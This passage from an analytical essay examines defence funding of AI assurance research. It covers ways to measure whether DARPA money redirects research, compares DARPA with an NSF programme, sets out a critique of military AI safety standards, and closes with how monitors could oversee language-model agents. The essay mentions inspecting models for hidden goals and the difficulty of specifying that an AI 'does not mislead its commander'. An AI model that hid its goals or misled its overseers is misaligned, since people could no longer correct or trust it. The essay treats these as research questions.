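A bibliometric study, which analyses large numbers of publications, could test these impressions. Researchers would first collect papers that acknowledge a defence funder, searching for contract numbers as well as funders' names because authors write the names in many ways. They could start with the DARPA programme's own lists. For example, *Sanjit Seshia's Publications*, on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, lists five papers by one of the Berkeley professors involved. The researchers would then collect papers on similar machines from the same conferences and years that acknowledge only civilian funders. Two readers would sort both groups by topic without seeing who funded them.

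They would also have to decide how to divide the credit. The paper on the self-driving car lists eight sources of money from five funders, including four from the National Science Foundation. DARPA could be credited with the whole paper, a fifth of it or an eighth. Crediting each funder with the whole paper would overstate every funder's role.

To tell whether an award redirected research or added to it, the study would need to track people as well as papers. Suppose the members of a research group publish two papers a year on assurance and four on other subjects before an award, then five a year on assurance afterwards. If their papers on other subjects fall to one a year, the award has redirected their work. If they still publish four, perhaps because the award paid for new students, it has added research.

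The subject was also growing, so some of the increase might have happened without the award. If similar groups without an award went from two assurance papers to three, the award accounts for only two of the three extra papers. The best comparison would be with groups that narrowly missed an award, but agencies seldom publish the names of rejected applicants. New students are also hard to account for, because they might have worked on something else at another university.

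### Civilian money for the same research

The National Science Foundation (NSF)'s nearest equivalent is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme announced in 2023 with support from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about risks from AI. Like DARPA, the NSF wanted better monitors and evidence of safety beyond a fixed set of tests. It also asked for ways to inspect a trained model's internal logic for behaviour that ordinary tests would miss, which is closer to searching for hidden or mistaken goals than most of the tools on DARPA's list are.

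This comparison slightly supports the view that military funding narrows the subject, but the two programmes began about six years apart. Concern about what large models might learn grew a great deal in that time, and a DARPA programme started in 2023 might have asked for the same thing.

The two kinds of money support some of the same researchers. The papers on Marabou, the taxiing aircraft and the self-driving car list both the foundation and DARPA in their acknowledgements. A laboratory with both grants can use one for theory and the other for a demonstration. This overlap makes DARPA's contribution harder to isolate, but it also suggests that these groups would have worked on assurance without DARPA's money, though probably less.

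### Whether military use lowers safety standards

Even if defence money adds useful research, military adoption of AI could do harm by changing what counts as safe. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this is happening. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They blame AI companies and AI safety organisations for bringing looser definitions of safety into defence, and they want to preserve traditional military safety standards.

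Their argument begins with the question of how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War, suggested that nuclear power should expose people to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, similar to the risks they accept in ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

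Safety engineers then turn such decisions into numerical targets. On one common four-level scale, a protective system at level 1 fails between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and one at level 4 fails at most once in 10,000 times. A monitor that catches nine in ten of an aircraft's errors would barely reach level 1. Engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate level 4 by testing alone.

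Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in AI companies' safety frameworks. In engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets a preset target. They criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to help set the target. They also object to companies' promises that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because the companies do not quantify the promises or define the words. An official who sees the term "safety case" might assume that a product has passed a much stricter test than it has.

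Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They say the task force assessed general capabilities instead of safety in particular uses, and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments. They fear that low standards could spread to policing, energy and other civilian uses, because military and civilian standards influence each other.

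The point about missing thresholds is convincing and also applies to some of DARPA's research. Berkeley's team judged a 14 per cent failure rate far too high for the taxiing aircraft, but nobody had specified an acceptable rate. The evidence that lower standards will spread is much weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West link military and civil standards by citing a presentation called "Nato use of civil standards", but that title suggests that civil standards influence military ones. Their doubts about what AI can do have also quickly become dated since April 2025, though a more capable model still needs a stated limit on how often it may fail.

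Defenders of military funding can reply that the armed forces have a strong interest in reliability because their own soldiers work beside the machines. Some officials have acted on that interest. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. The armed forces can also pay for research that companies neglect because it may take decades or has no obvious market.

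The history of the tools supports only part of this reply. Intel helped fund Reluplex before DARPA's programme existed, and Ford and Toyota supported related work, so companies did not neglect verification of small networks. But they have much less reason to study robots that lose contact in a hostile forest.

Reliability also protects some people better than others. A weapon that always hits the target its software selects is reliable, but that reliability doesn't protect a farmer whom the software has mistaken for a soldier. A deadline, such as the Army's 2028 target for autonomous vehicles, can also take priority over an interest in reliability.

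### Language models and agents

Defence funders have begun to apply assurance research to large language models. In May 2023, Cofer described Collins' part in ANSR, DARPA's neuro-symbolic programme, as work on perception and control for systems such as reconnaissance aircraft. Liu, who leads a team from Collins and the University of Texas at Austin in the same programme, now describes its subject as fine-tuning language models, or further training models that already work. This is a small case of redirection to a different kind of system under the same funder and broad approach, though the researchers may have wanted the change as much as DARPA did.

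Two other DARPA projects, AICRAFT and AI Quantified, come closer to addressing the questions that the tools listed earlier do not cover, but two projects are too few to show how much of the defence research budget now goes to language models.

The older tools will not transfer easily to leading language models, partly because these models are far larger than any network in the 2026 verification competition. Defining the requirements mathematically may be a harder problem than size. The wildfire team could write its requirement as an inequality between two scores, but nobody knows how to write "does not mislead its commander" in that form.

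Monitors look more promising because they do not require a proof about the model. For an agent that orders supplies, a monitor could check each order against a spending limit and pass doubtful ones to a person. Finding a safe fallback is harder. A drone can usually hover, but if the monitor stops the supply agent after it has cancelled a unit's old fuel delivery and before it has ordered the new one, the unit may run out of fuel.
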